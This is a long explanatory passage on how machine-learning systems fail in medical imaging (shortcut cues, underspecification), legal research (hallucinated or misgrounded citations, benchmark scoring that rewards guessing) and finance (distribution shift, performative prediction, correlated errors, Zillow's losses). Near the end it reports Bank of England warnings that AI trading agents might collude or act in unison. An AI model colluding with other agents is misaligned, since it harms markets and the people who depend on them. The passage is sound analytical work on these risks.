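There is little evidence that these networks harmed patients. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use was probably "rare or nonexistent", because doctors normally diagnose COVID-19 with a laboratory test. At least one such network, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether the hospitals used it for patients or only for research.

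### Underspecification

DeGrave's team tried to recreate published COVID-19 networks and found that the same instructions could produce a range of different networks. DeGrave attributes this to randomness in training in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues studied the consequences of such variation in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020).

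A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different networks that do equally well on the test set. This differs from the drain example, where the drain was the more useful cue, so almost any network trained on the archive would come to rely on it. When two cues are equally useful in the training data, the loss function does not favor the medically relevant one, and which cue a network uses may depend on its random starting weights.

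To test for this, they train the same network several times on the same data, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. They then compare the versions on the ordinary test set and on stress tests, which use inputs chosen to check for a particular behavior. If the versions agree on the test set but differ on the stress tests, the training procedure is underspecified.

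D'Amour and colleagues made ten versions of a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. They adapted each version from a network already trained on ordinary photographs, starting each adaptation with different random weights. The ten had similar AUCs on the 3,712 images of the standard test set. On 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data, their AUCs varied more than the smaller sample would explain (p = 0.007). Two versions had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. A clinic that referred patients above some predicted probability of disease could therefore refer different patients depending on which version it received.

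The other case, a classifier of skin conditions, gave weaker evidence. Accuracy within some skin types varied more between the ten versions than overall accuracy did, but the difference was statistically significant only for type IV on the Fitzpatrick scale, a standard grading of skin color (798 images, p = 0.03). One such result among four comparisons could easily be due to chance, and D'Amour and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory.

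Their results for ordinary photographs show more clearly how large the effect can be. Fifty versions of an ImageNet classifier had an average accuracy of 75.9% on the standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the photographs, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. The versions that did best on the standard test were not reliably the best on the stress tests, so choosing the highest scorer would not have solved the problem.

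Underspecification also limits how long a list of known failures stays useful. If a company retrains its network with the same data and settings but a new random seed, the new network may get nearly the same test score but make some of its errors on different patients.

### Evidence from newer systems

Researchers still considered hidden subgroups an open problem in 2026. According to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), failures in medical imaging are often concentrated in subgroups that differ in anatomy, demographics or equipment, and developers' records do not always identify these subgroups. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that the usual check, which compares results by recorded attributes such as age or sex, cannot detect failures caused by unrecorded properties of the image. Novelty detectors also have difficulty detecting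 small changes in how a hospital takes its images, because these changes can reduce accuracy without making the network's internal representation of the images unusual. Clustering depends on the same representation, which may omit the property that causes the errors.

*Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities* compares results from recent chest X-ray software and from doctors on images with and without medical devices such as tubes. In one of the two parts of the study, doctors working without the software found 78.4% of the abnormal opacities in the lungs when a device was present and 90.2% when none was. The software on its own found 100% with a device and 96.7% without. It may be using a shortcut, treating devices as evidence of disease because sicker patients are more likely to have them. But the difference is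 small, and the software may simply be better than people at detecting opacities when a device is in the image. A direct test would be to add or remove the devices digitally and see whether the output changes, much as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers.

Multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, have had more basic difficulties. *Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models for Central Venous Catheter Assessment* compares several with experienced intensive-care doctors on chest X-rays, using balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of positive and negative cases that a reader gets right. The doctors scored about 0.95 at judging where a catheter entered the body, while the models scored between 0.52 and 0.54. For findings related to pneumothorax, the models scored 0.500, the same as giving one answer for every image, though there were few positive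 cases. Because the models' scores were so close to guessing, these results are evidence of poor performance but do not show whether the models use shortcuts.

### What external validation catches and misses

External validation means testing a network on images from hospitals that supplied none of its training data. It is good at exposing cues specific to one place, such as a hospital's metal markers or its brand of scanner. In both the pneumonia and the COVID-19 studies, it revealed inflated scores that ordinary test sets had not.

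Testing a network at a new hospital may not reveal shortcuts that work everywhere. Most hospitals treat collapsed lungs with drains, so a network that detects drains may also score well at a new one. Zech and colleagues make this point and suggest that a pneumonia network could learn to recognize portable scanners, which hospitals use for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back, in images from both new and familiar hospitals. If sex or beam direction is correlated with COVID-19 in both groups of hospitals, part of the remaining AUC of 0.76 may also come from shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of disease account for only a minority of their networks' performance, although they did not measure the share directly.

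A network can also score lower at a new hospital without having learned the wrong cue, because hospitals differ in how sick their patients are and in how they label images. At Mount Sinai, the labelling software counted pneumonia as present even if the radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility. Zech and colleagues note that a network could even score higher on images from a new hospital than on images from the hospital where it was trained, for example if doctors had selected clear cases for the external test set.

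Small samples are another difficulty. With 39 pneumonia cases, the Indiana test could only narrow the AUC of the combined network to between 0.745 and 0.885, and it was far too small to reveal a subgroup that made up a tenth of those cases. Results can also go out of date within one institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 network on two sets of patients from the same institution. The AUC was 0.76 for the set that ended in February 2021 and 0.67 for the one that ran until January 2022.

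External validation works best when researchers test the classifier on images from several hospitals, report results separately for important subgroups and check which parts of the image affect the output. Even then, the tests use stored images, so finding out whether patients benefit requires a clinical trial.

### Whether more data solves the problem

Many developers expect larger and more varied training sets to remove shortcuts, and some evidence supports this. The pneumonia network trained on X-rays from both hospitals had the highest AUC on its own test set and in Indiana, though the confidence intervals for Indiana overlap. Haynes studied networks trained on small COVID-19 collections. Training them first on other chest X-rays, instead of only on ordinary photographs, made their performance drop significantly less between datasets and made them rely less on parts of the image outside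 the lungs. Janizek told Physics World that better data had a large effect on the COVID-19 networks, while changes to their design had little.

The composition of the data matters more than the amount. In the drain example, ten times as many images from the same archive would leave the average gradient unchanged, because the proportions would be the same. Adding a second hospital can even create a shortcut if its disease rate is different, as happened with Mount Sinai and the NIH. DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital contribute both positive and negative cases, and results from the artificial training sets with equal pneumonia rates support this. The recommendation will not help with a cue like the drain, which appears with the disease in every hospital.

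Larger networks and training sets have not eliminated underspecification either. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a larger image classifier that had first trained on about 300 million photographs. It was 55.5% accurate on the pixelated images, compared with 19.7% for the smaller network. But its accuracy on low-contrast images still varied between versions, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, compared with 0.1 on the standard test.

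If developers know about a shortcut, they can often deal with it directly. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* describes a network whose developers excluded all images with drains and marked the location of each pneumothorax in the training images. Its AUC was above 0.94, so a network can detect pneumothorax well without the cue. Another option is to change what training minimizes. In place of the average loss over all images, the computer can minimize the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

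minimize over w: max over g of L_g(w)

Here L_g(w) is the average loss for group g, such as pneumothorax patients without drains. Training can no longer improve the overall average at that group's expense. But *Beyond Metadata* notes that such methods usually need someone to define the groups or supply enough labels to approximate them. A radiologist could label images for drains once an audit had revealed the problem, but nobody at Mount Sinai could have labeled the inverted images until someone had noticed them.

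## Why legal research tools invent or misstate authorities

Medical image classifiers go wrong by relying on a misleading cue. Language models also go wrong when they lack the relevant information, because they can give a fluent answer about a fact that was not in their training data. A hallucination is fluent output from a language model that is false or not supported by the source it cites. In legal work, hallucinations often concern authorities, which are the court decisions, statutes and rules that lawyers cite to support a claim about the law.

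### How a model writes a citation

US case citations follow a fixed pattern. In "Brown v. Board of Education, 347 U.S. 483 (1954)", the numbers give the volume, the first page and the year. A language model working without a database predicts these numbers one token at a time, like the rest of its text. After "Brown v. Board of Education, 347 U.S.", it gives almost all the probability to "483", because its training text contains that sequence many times. For an obscure case, the model may have learned only the pattern, so it divides the probability among many page numbers, any of which will look as convincing as the right one. It can invent an entire case in the same way, with plausible parties, a court, a year and a quotation from the judge.

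Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who keeps a database of errors in AI-assisted legal briefs, says citations are easy to fake because they follow a uniform format (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, The Straits Times, 2026). No lawyer knows every past case, so the only way to check that a citation is real is to look it up.

### What retrieval changes

Legal research companies try to solve this problem with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software first searches a database for passages related to the user's question. It often does this by converting the question and the passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then finding the closest matches. It adds the passages it finds to the prompt from which the model writes its answer. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) compares this to taking an open-book exam.

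Retrieval makes it easier to cite cases that exist, but it may find the wrong ones. A passage can closely match the wording of a question and still come from another state or from a decision that a higher court has overruled. When Magesh and colleagues asked LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI about abortion law, it cited a real decision that was still valid. But that decision described a standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022, and the tool presented the standard as current law.

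They also asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. Lexis+ AI returned a real case by a different judge, probably because the short court order used the word "judge" nine times and one of the parties was named William Luther.

Magesh and colleagues call an answer misgrounded if it cites a source that does not support what it says. They count an answer as a hallucination if it is incorrect or misgrounded. Companies have used narrower definitions. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes checking whether the authority supports the claim for the relevant jurisdiction, date, court and stage of the case, not just whether it exists.

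A misgrounded citation is harder to catch than an invented one. A search will usually show that a case does not exist, but someone has to read a real case to discover that it does not support the claim it is cited for.

### A partial theory of invented facts

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain part of this behavior by comparing two tasks: generating a valid answer and recognizing one. Take all the plausible answers to some question and divide them into a set of valid answers, V, and a set of errors, E. Now imagine a test called Is-It-Valid. Half its items are valid answers drawn from the training text, and half are errors picked at random from E. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this test, by labeling an answer valid if the model would generate it with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai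 and colleagues prove that

generation error rate ≥ 2 × (Is-It-Valid error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures poor calibration as the difference between how often the model's output is above the 1/|E| threshold and how often the training text is.

The classifier in the proof can make two kinds of mistake. If it labels an error as valid, the model generates that error with a probability above 1/|E|, while the test includes it with a probability of only 1/(2|E|), so the mistake adds at least twice as much to the generation error rate as to the test error rate. If the classifier labels valid answers as errors, the model gives each of them a low probability. But a well-calibrated model still produces low-probability answers about as often as they appear in the training text. When errors greatly outnumber valid answers, valid answers can make up only a small part of that output, so most of it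 must be false.

Models can recognize valid answers more reliably when those answers follow a pattern. They rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's. For facts like birthdays, Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate from the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. They build on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. If 20% of the examples in a large sample appear only once, about 20% of further examples will probably be new, and a model has no basis for answering questions about those new facts.

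For birthdays, where each person has 364 wrong dates, the theorem gives the following bound with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples. If the singleton rate is 20% and the model is perfectly calibrated, it must get at least 18% of answers wrong with 100 million examples. With one million examples, this minimum falls to about 8% because the correction for chance is larger.

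Famous Supreme Court decisions appear in many documents, while an ordinary trial court ruling may appear in one or none. The theory therefore suggests that models will invent details mostly about obscure cases. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) found that 66.9% of references to precedents in the models' answers were hallucinations, compared with 14.8% of references to statutes. This provides some indirect support for the theory because statutes probably appear more often in training text, but they differ from precedents in other ways too.

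The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The training text contains no errors. Real text does, which should make the error rate higher.
- People ask about facts in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. Lawyers may ask about obscure cases more often.
- Each fact has one correct answer, chosen at random, and one way to write it. Real citations are partly predictable, since volume numbers rise over time, for example.
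- The model is well calibrated. This is usually roughly true after initial training on text, but further training can change it.

The bound does not make hallucination inevitable. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. But it would say "I don't know" more often than the phrase appears in its training text, so it would be poorly calibrated in the theorem's sense.

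Kalai and colleagues' theory therefore predicts a class of errors and their minimum average rate, but not which citation in a particular brief is false. A developer could check which cases are missing from the training data, but would still not know which of them lawyers will ask about or whether the model will abstain. The singleton calculation also has little bearing on misgrounded citations, where the correct text may be in the prompt but the model misinterprets it.

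### Why models guess instead of abstaining

Developers train models further after the initial stage, partly to reduce hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this effort. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Suppose a model has a 30% chance of giving the right page number. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, guessing averages 0.3 points and abstaining earns zero. If a wrong answer instead loses three points, guessing averages 0.3 − 0.7 × 3, or −1.8, so abstaining is better. In general, if a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above t, which is 75% for a three-point penalty.

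In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* in 2026, the same researchers tested how scoring affects the apparent value of a simple remedy. They had a model answer each of 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain if it judged the two answers inconsistent. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the share of correct answers fell from 71% to 61%, while the published scores imply that wrong answers fell from 28% to 9%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject this change, even though it removed about two-thirds of the errors.

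When the researchers then stated the scoring rule in each question, the remedy improved the scores of all four models they tested, at every penalty. Without the remedy, all four scored below zero when the penalty for a wrong answer was three points or more, so they would have scored higher by never answering. The experiment shows that accuracy scores discourage abstention, but it does not measure how many hallucinations in released products this causes. Retrieval does not remove the incentive to guess, because a guess can still earn points when the search finds nothing useful.

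### Tests of commercial legal tools

Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale carried out the best-known test of commercial products in spring 2024. They publicly registered their 202 questions before running the evaluation, so they could not choose questions based on the results. Eighty covered general legal research, 70 concerned a particular jurisdiction or a change in the law, 30 asked for simple facts about cases or citations, and 22 contained a false premise. Legal experts graded every answer by hand. Another grader, who had not seen the original grades, checked 48 answers and agreed with the original grade on 85.4% of them.

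Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on 17%. The remaining 18% of its answers were incomplete, meaning it declined to answer or gave no source for its claims. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42%, incomplete on 25% and hallucinated on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI, also a Thomson Reuters product, hallucinated on just over one in six questions, but 62% of its answers were incomplete. Nearly half of its remaining answers were hallucinations. All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without retrieval.

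Many of the mistakes involved real cases. Westlaw's tool stated the opposite of what the Supreme Court ruled in *Robers v. United States*, and in another case it presented a defendant's announcement as the court's view. It also made up a paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules, so retrieval had not eliminated invented authorities. The tool's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave it more chances to make mistakes.

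The hallucination rates do not show how often lawyers get bad answers in ordinary work, because the researchers chose questions to test different weaknesses and lawyers may ask a different mix. Even if the 202 questions had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval around Westlaw's 33% would run from about 27% to 40%. LexisNexis also released a new version of its tool soon after the test.

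Little evidence has been published on newer tools. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that independent evaluations appear slowly, measure different tasks and test each product at only one point in time. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) still cites the Stanford figure of about one in six, but also presents a new analysis of retrieval systems and stresses that hallucinations vary with the type of question.

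Newer general-purpose models have not consistently done better. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. Misgrounded citations may also remain a problem in commercial tools. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that the Westlaw and Lexis assistants often cite cases that do not support the stated principle. This is one person's experience and does not provide an error rate.

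### From one citation to a whole brief

A low error rate per citation can still produce many faulty briefs. Suppose each citation has a 1% chance of being wrong and a brief contains 20 of them. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in the brief is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. A firm that filed 100 such briefs without checking them should expect about 18 to contain a wrong citation. To reduce the chance to 1% per brief, the tool would need an error rate of about one in 2,000 citations.

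Errors may cluster, since a model that lacks information about an obscure topic may invent several authorities at once. At a 1% error rate, a brief with 20 citations contains 0.2 errors on average. If errors always came in groups of five, 4% of briefs would contain errors, with at least five in each. The Stanford rates cannot be used directly in this calculation because they apply to whole answers, which may contain several citations.

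### The record in court

Charlotin's database lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, along with some in which AI use was only alleged. The database contained about 712 cases at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 10, 2026, it contained 2,184, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal-technology vendor Vaquill.

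The growth may now be slowing. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports research showing that the number of cases worldwide fell in the second and third quarters of 2026. Part of the fall could reflect delays in recording cases. *Commit or Abstain?* counts 2,203 cases in what appears to be the same database, 1,264 of them from 2026. That leaves 939 from earlier years, over 200 more than the database contained at the end of 2025. Many older cases must therefore have entered it late.

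The database also misses many errors. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that courts miss some hallucinations and do not mention all the ones they notice, and that most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to search. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI, so the count is not enough to calculate an error rate.

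Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 errors. Of these, 53% were invented citations, 26% misrepresented real cases and 20% were false quotations. The true share of misrepresented cases is probably higher, because they are harder to detect. People representing themselves were responsible for 60% of the US cases.

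Most of the filings came from users of general chatbots, but three of Charlotin's entries for late April 2026 name specialized tools. One attributes seven invented cases to LexisNexis, another attributes three to its Protégé assistant, and the third attributes one invented and one misrepresented case to Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel. False authorities have also appeared in judges' orders. In *Payne v. State*, the database lists AI use by both a prosecutor and a judge, and Georgia's Supreme Court vacated the trial court's order in May 2026.

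The Straits Times reports that a lawyer in a Louisiana personal injury case from the same month used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to write a motion to exclude evidence. A law clerk found fabricated quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reviewing it, despite his duty to check. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. then found seven quotations that either did not appear in the decisions cited or misrepresented them. On May 18, he fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course on using AI, but he also granted part of the motion. The clerk's discovery had shown what kind of error to expect, but someone still had to compare each quotation with the original decision to find the remaining false ones.

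## How financial models fail when the market changes or reacts to them

In finance, a prediction can change the outcome it predicts, whereas a classifier's output does not change a patient's correct diagnosis and a chatbot's misquotation does not change the text of a court decision. If a model rates a borrower as risky, the lender may charge a higher interest rate, and the borrower may default on a loan they would have repaid at a lower rate. A share price can fall because funds forecast a fall and sold. Financial models also depend on relationships that hold for some years and then break down, and many firms may use similar models and make similar errors at the same time. All these problems affect older statistical models as well as neural networks.

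### When old relationships stop holding

Suppose 8% of heavily indebted homeowners lose their income in a typical year. While house prices are rising, seven in eight of these people sell their homes and repay their loans, so only 1% of the heavily indebted homeowners default. A network trained on those years will predict a 1% default rate for such borrowers. If prices then fall, selling a home no longer raises enough to repay the loan, and up to 8% default.

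This distribution shift is harder to notice than the one caused by a hospital's new scanner. The relationship between application and repayment has changed, but the loan applications look the same as before, so they would not set off a novelty detector.

A longer history helps only if it includes events like those the model will face. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) argue that financial crises are infrequent and unique, which makes them hard for machine learning to handle. Forty years of daily prices contain about 10,000 observations but perhaps only three crises. Even if a model coped with all three, its failure rate in similar crises could be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. That limit assumes that the next crisis is drawn from the same distribution as the last three, which is doubtful if every crisis is unique.

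Lenders can retrain on recent data, but they have to choose how far back to go. A network trained on the last two years of data adapts quickly but learns nothing from a crash ten years ago, while one trained on thirty years learns many relationships that no longer hold. Deep networks may be more vulnerable to market changes than simple formulas because they can fit patterns peculiar to one period, but there is little public evidence on this.

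### When a prediction changes the outcome

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome it was meant to predict. In the paper's example, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default, so it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

In performative prediction, the source of the examples is no longer fixed, because it depends on the model. If D(w) is the distribution of borrowers and outcomes that results from using a model with weights w, the performative risk is

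PR(w) = the average of ℓ(f(x; w), y) over examples (x, y) from D(w)

The weights now affect the risk through both the predictions and the data, but ordinary training accounts only for the effect through the predictions. The bank usually does not know how D(w) changes with w, and it can observe the reaction to a model only after deploying it.

The usual response is to retrain on data collected while the last model was in use. Suppose 10% of a group of borrowers default at the bank's lowest interest rate. The bank raises the interest rate in line with predicted risk, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds 0.3 points to the actual default rate. A model trained on loans at the lowest interest rate predicts 10%, but 13% default. The next model predicts 13%, but 13.9% default. After a few more rounds, the predicted and actual default rates both settle at about 14.3%.

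Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining on the data it produces gives the same model again. The bank's checks would show perfect calibration but would not reveal that its own pricing caused 4.3 of the 14.3 points. If each predicted point instead added more than one point to the default rate, the predictions would keep rising until the loans were too expensive for anyone in the group.

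A stable model does not necessarily have the lowest performative risk. In this example, the stable model has an average squared error of about 0.122. A model that predicted no defaults would have an error of only 0.100, because everyone would get the lowest interest rate and only 10% would default. That model has the lower error even though it underestimates the risk of default, so minimizing performative risk does not guarantee accurate predictions.

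Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curving upward in every direction, like a bowl) and a small change in the weights causes only a small change in the data. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. The theorem does not cover deep networks, because their loss is not convex in the weights.

Later research relaxes these conditions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) lets the data depend on a network's predictions instead of directly on its weights. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of algorithms, which update the model as new data arrive, reaches stability however the population reacts. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), the stable solution is a mixture of models,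 and the system draws one at random before making predictions. This random draw could be awkward for a lender that must give rejected applicants reasons.

The theory also assumes that using the same model at two different times produces the same distribution of data. But real economies also change on their own, so a bank that sees defaults rise may not know whether to blame a recession or its own interest rates. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) studies how to detect the changes that a model's own predictions cause. Lenders also never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses these missing outcomes together with performative effects.

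The size of these effects in actual lending is much less clear. Perdomo and colleagues tested their methods on a real data set but simulated people's reactions to the model, so their experiment does not measure how strongly borrowers respond.

### When many firms make the same mistake

Suppose five lenders each wrongly reject 5% of creditworthy applicants. If their mistakes are independent, about three in every 10 million creditworthy applicants (0.05⁵) will be rejected by all five. If the lenders all use the same model, they make the same mistakes, and 500,000 in every 10 million cannot borrow from any of them.

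Even a small overlap between the models' mistakes makes a large difference. Suppose 1% of creditworthy applicants have an error in their credit file that causes all five models to reject them, and the remaining mistakes are independent. Each lender still wrongly rejects 5%, but about 100,000 of the 10 million applicants now cannot borrow from any of the five. A regulator that tested each lender separately could not tell the three situations apart, because it would find a 5% error rate every time.

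*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures this kind of overlap in language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. It counts only questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two accurate models will agree on many correct answers even if their errors are unrelated. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

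Models from the same company or with the same underlying design made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. The measure treats all wrong answers alike, so some of the agreement may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer.

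To see how this might affect people, Kim and colleagues had 20 language models rate résumés and simulated a market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose applicants independently at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these rejections were correct, because the applicants were a poor fit for the job.

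In a second simulation, each firm had one job to fill and each applicant could accept only one job. Firms hired the best applicants when they all used the latest models, even though those models made more similar choices than randomly selected models did. A firm therefore has little reason to pick a less accurate model just to differ from other firms. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when every firm used the same model, because the favored applicants had several offers to choose from. This benefit may not apply to credit, where a lender has no fixed number of loans to make.

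Kim and colleagues' newest models date from late 2024. In *Monocultural Biases* (2026), Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona tested ten models from ten companies, all released in 2025 or later. Each model chose between two invented job applicants for vacancies in 76 occupations, both before and after post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. The share of applicants that every model rejected rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after it.

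Post-trained models were better at matching applicants' skills to the job and so agreed more often about who was stronger, which probably explains much of the increase. But they also shared a new bias against older applicants, whom they were 3.6% less likely to choose than the earlier versions were. This shift appeared in eight of the ten models. For some combinations of race, sex and age, the share of applicants rejected by every model reached 21.7%.

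These experiments concern hiring and quiz questions, so they give only indirect evidence about finance. Bone and colleagues tested language models small enough to run on a single processor, while many lenders use models trained on tables of financial data. Bone and colleagues do cite one study closer to finance, in which language models behaved more alike than people did in experimental markets for predicting prices. Without access to lenders' own models, outside researchers can't calculate how often the models' mistakes overlap.

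### The argument about financial stability

When lenders' models make overlapping mistakes, the same people are denied credit, and overlapping mistakes in trading could also move prices. Gensler and Bailey (2020), in *Deep Learning and Financial Stability*, argue that widespread use of deep learning could make the financial system more fragile, even if each firm's model works well. Good models require a lot of data and computing power, so many firms may come to depend on the same few suppliers. The firms' models would then respond to news in similar ways. Gensler and Bailey think existing regulation is likely to fall short because it dates from an earlier generation of data analysis.

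Similar models could make a fall in prices worse. In a simple example, ten funds own the same share, and each sells once the price has dropped by a certain percentage. Each sale lowers the price by another half a percentage point. Bad news then cuts the price by 2%. If the funds' thresholds are 2%, 3%, 4% and so on, only the first fund sells, and the total fall is 2.5%. If all ten use a model with a 2% threshold, they all sell and the price falls by 7%. Each model's forecast of a further fall would look correct afterwards, although the funds' own selling caused 5 of the 7 percentage points.

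Gensler repeated the warning as chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. According to MIT Sloan, he worried that reliance on a handful of base models could lead to "herding", with people using the same information and responding in the same way. His historical examples, in Reg Compliance Watch's *‘Deep learning’ foreshadows risks, says Gensler*, were subprime mortgages before 2008, the dot-com bubble and the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. These show how much damage herding can do, but investors and lenders herded without deep learning, so his argument depends on whether neural networks will make firms more alike than shared credit ratings and risk formulas already do.

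International regulators have not found clear evidence that AI causes firms to trade alike. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 countries created after the 2008 crisis, surveyed its members in early 2025 and received responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions. Few collected any data on this. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) reports "little empirical evidence that AI-driven market correlations affect market outcomes". It adds that direct measures, such as stress tests of how models interact, are not available, and proposes substitutes such as counting how many firms use each popular model.

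The FSB report also mentions a working paper that found that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in trading volume, price variability and the gap between buying and selling prices. This suggests that investors use ChatGPT widely enough to affect trading, but it does not establish that ChatGPT leads them to make the same mistakes.

Central bankers issued stronger warnings in 2026, mainly about AI agents, which can carry out a series of actions with little supervision. In June, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that trading agents could amplify volatility if they reacted in unison (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, said that such agents might collude or threaten liquidity, the ease with which investors can trade without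 moving the price much (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). In its own assessment that month, the committee raised similar concerns about agents at different institutions responding to similar information (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*).

These officials were describing risks, not losses that had already occurred. TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026) cites a survey in which 52% of financial-sector respondents reported using agents, but more than half of those were only running pilots. It lists fraud detection, customer service and back-office work as uses, but not trading.

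Many official warnings about AI and finance concern other dangers. In August 2026, FSB chair Andrew Bailey described cyber risk as the most immediate concern, according to The Straits Times' *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability*. The Bank of England has also warned repeatedly that shares in AI companies may be overpriced. When those shares fell in July, the Bank said investors had amplified the drop by unwinding stretched positions and reducing their borrowing, according to The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*. A fall in AI shares is therefore not in itself evidence that AI models made bad trading decisions.

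### Zillow's home-buying business

There may be little evidence of damage to whole markets, but the US property website Zillow's losses on price forecasts are well documented. Zillow started buying homes in 2018, planning to renovate and resell them within months. In November 2021, it announced that it would close this business, Zillow Offers, and cut about a quarter of its staff. It also reduced the stated value of its homes by $304 million, saying it had paid more for homes than it now expected to sell them for.

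In February 2021, Zillow began using its public price estimate, the Zestimate, as an opening cash offer for some homes, and that June it switched the Zestimate to a neural network. The company put the median error at 6.9% for homes that were not on the market. But estimating a home's current value differs from forecasting its price several months later, and chief executive Rich Barton blamed the closure of the home-buying business on how unpredictable future prices were.

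Such a business can survive large errors on individual homes if those errors are independent. Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021. Independent errors with a standard deviation of 10% would have produced an error in the average price with a standard deviation of only about 0.1%. A forecast 5% too high for the whole market would have affected every purchase, and buying more homes would have increased the loss without reducing the percentage error. Many lenders using the same model are similarly exposed to a shared error.

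Sellers' reactions could also have caused losses even if the model was accurate on average. Suppose half of a company's offers are 5% too high and half are 5% too low. Owners who know their homes well accept the high offers and refuse the low ones, so the company overpays by 5% on every home it buys. This is a performative effect, because the offers influence which homes the company buys.

Managers' decisions contributed too. In that quarter, Zillow bought more than three times as many homes as it sold. It had already paused new purchases in October because it lacked the workers to renovate and resell its backlog, and the delays meant it had to forecast further ahead. Shareholders who sued the company alleged that managers had also raised offers above the prices its models produced to win more sellers, which would make some of the overpayment deliberate.

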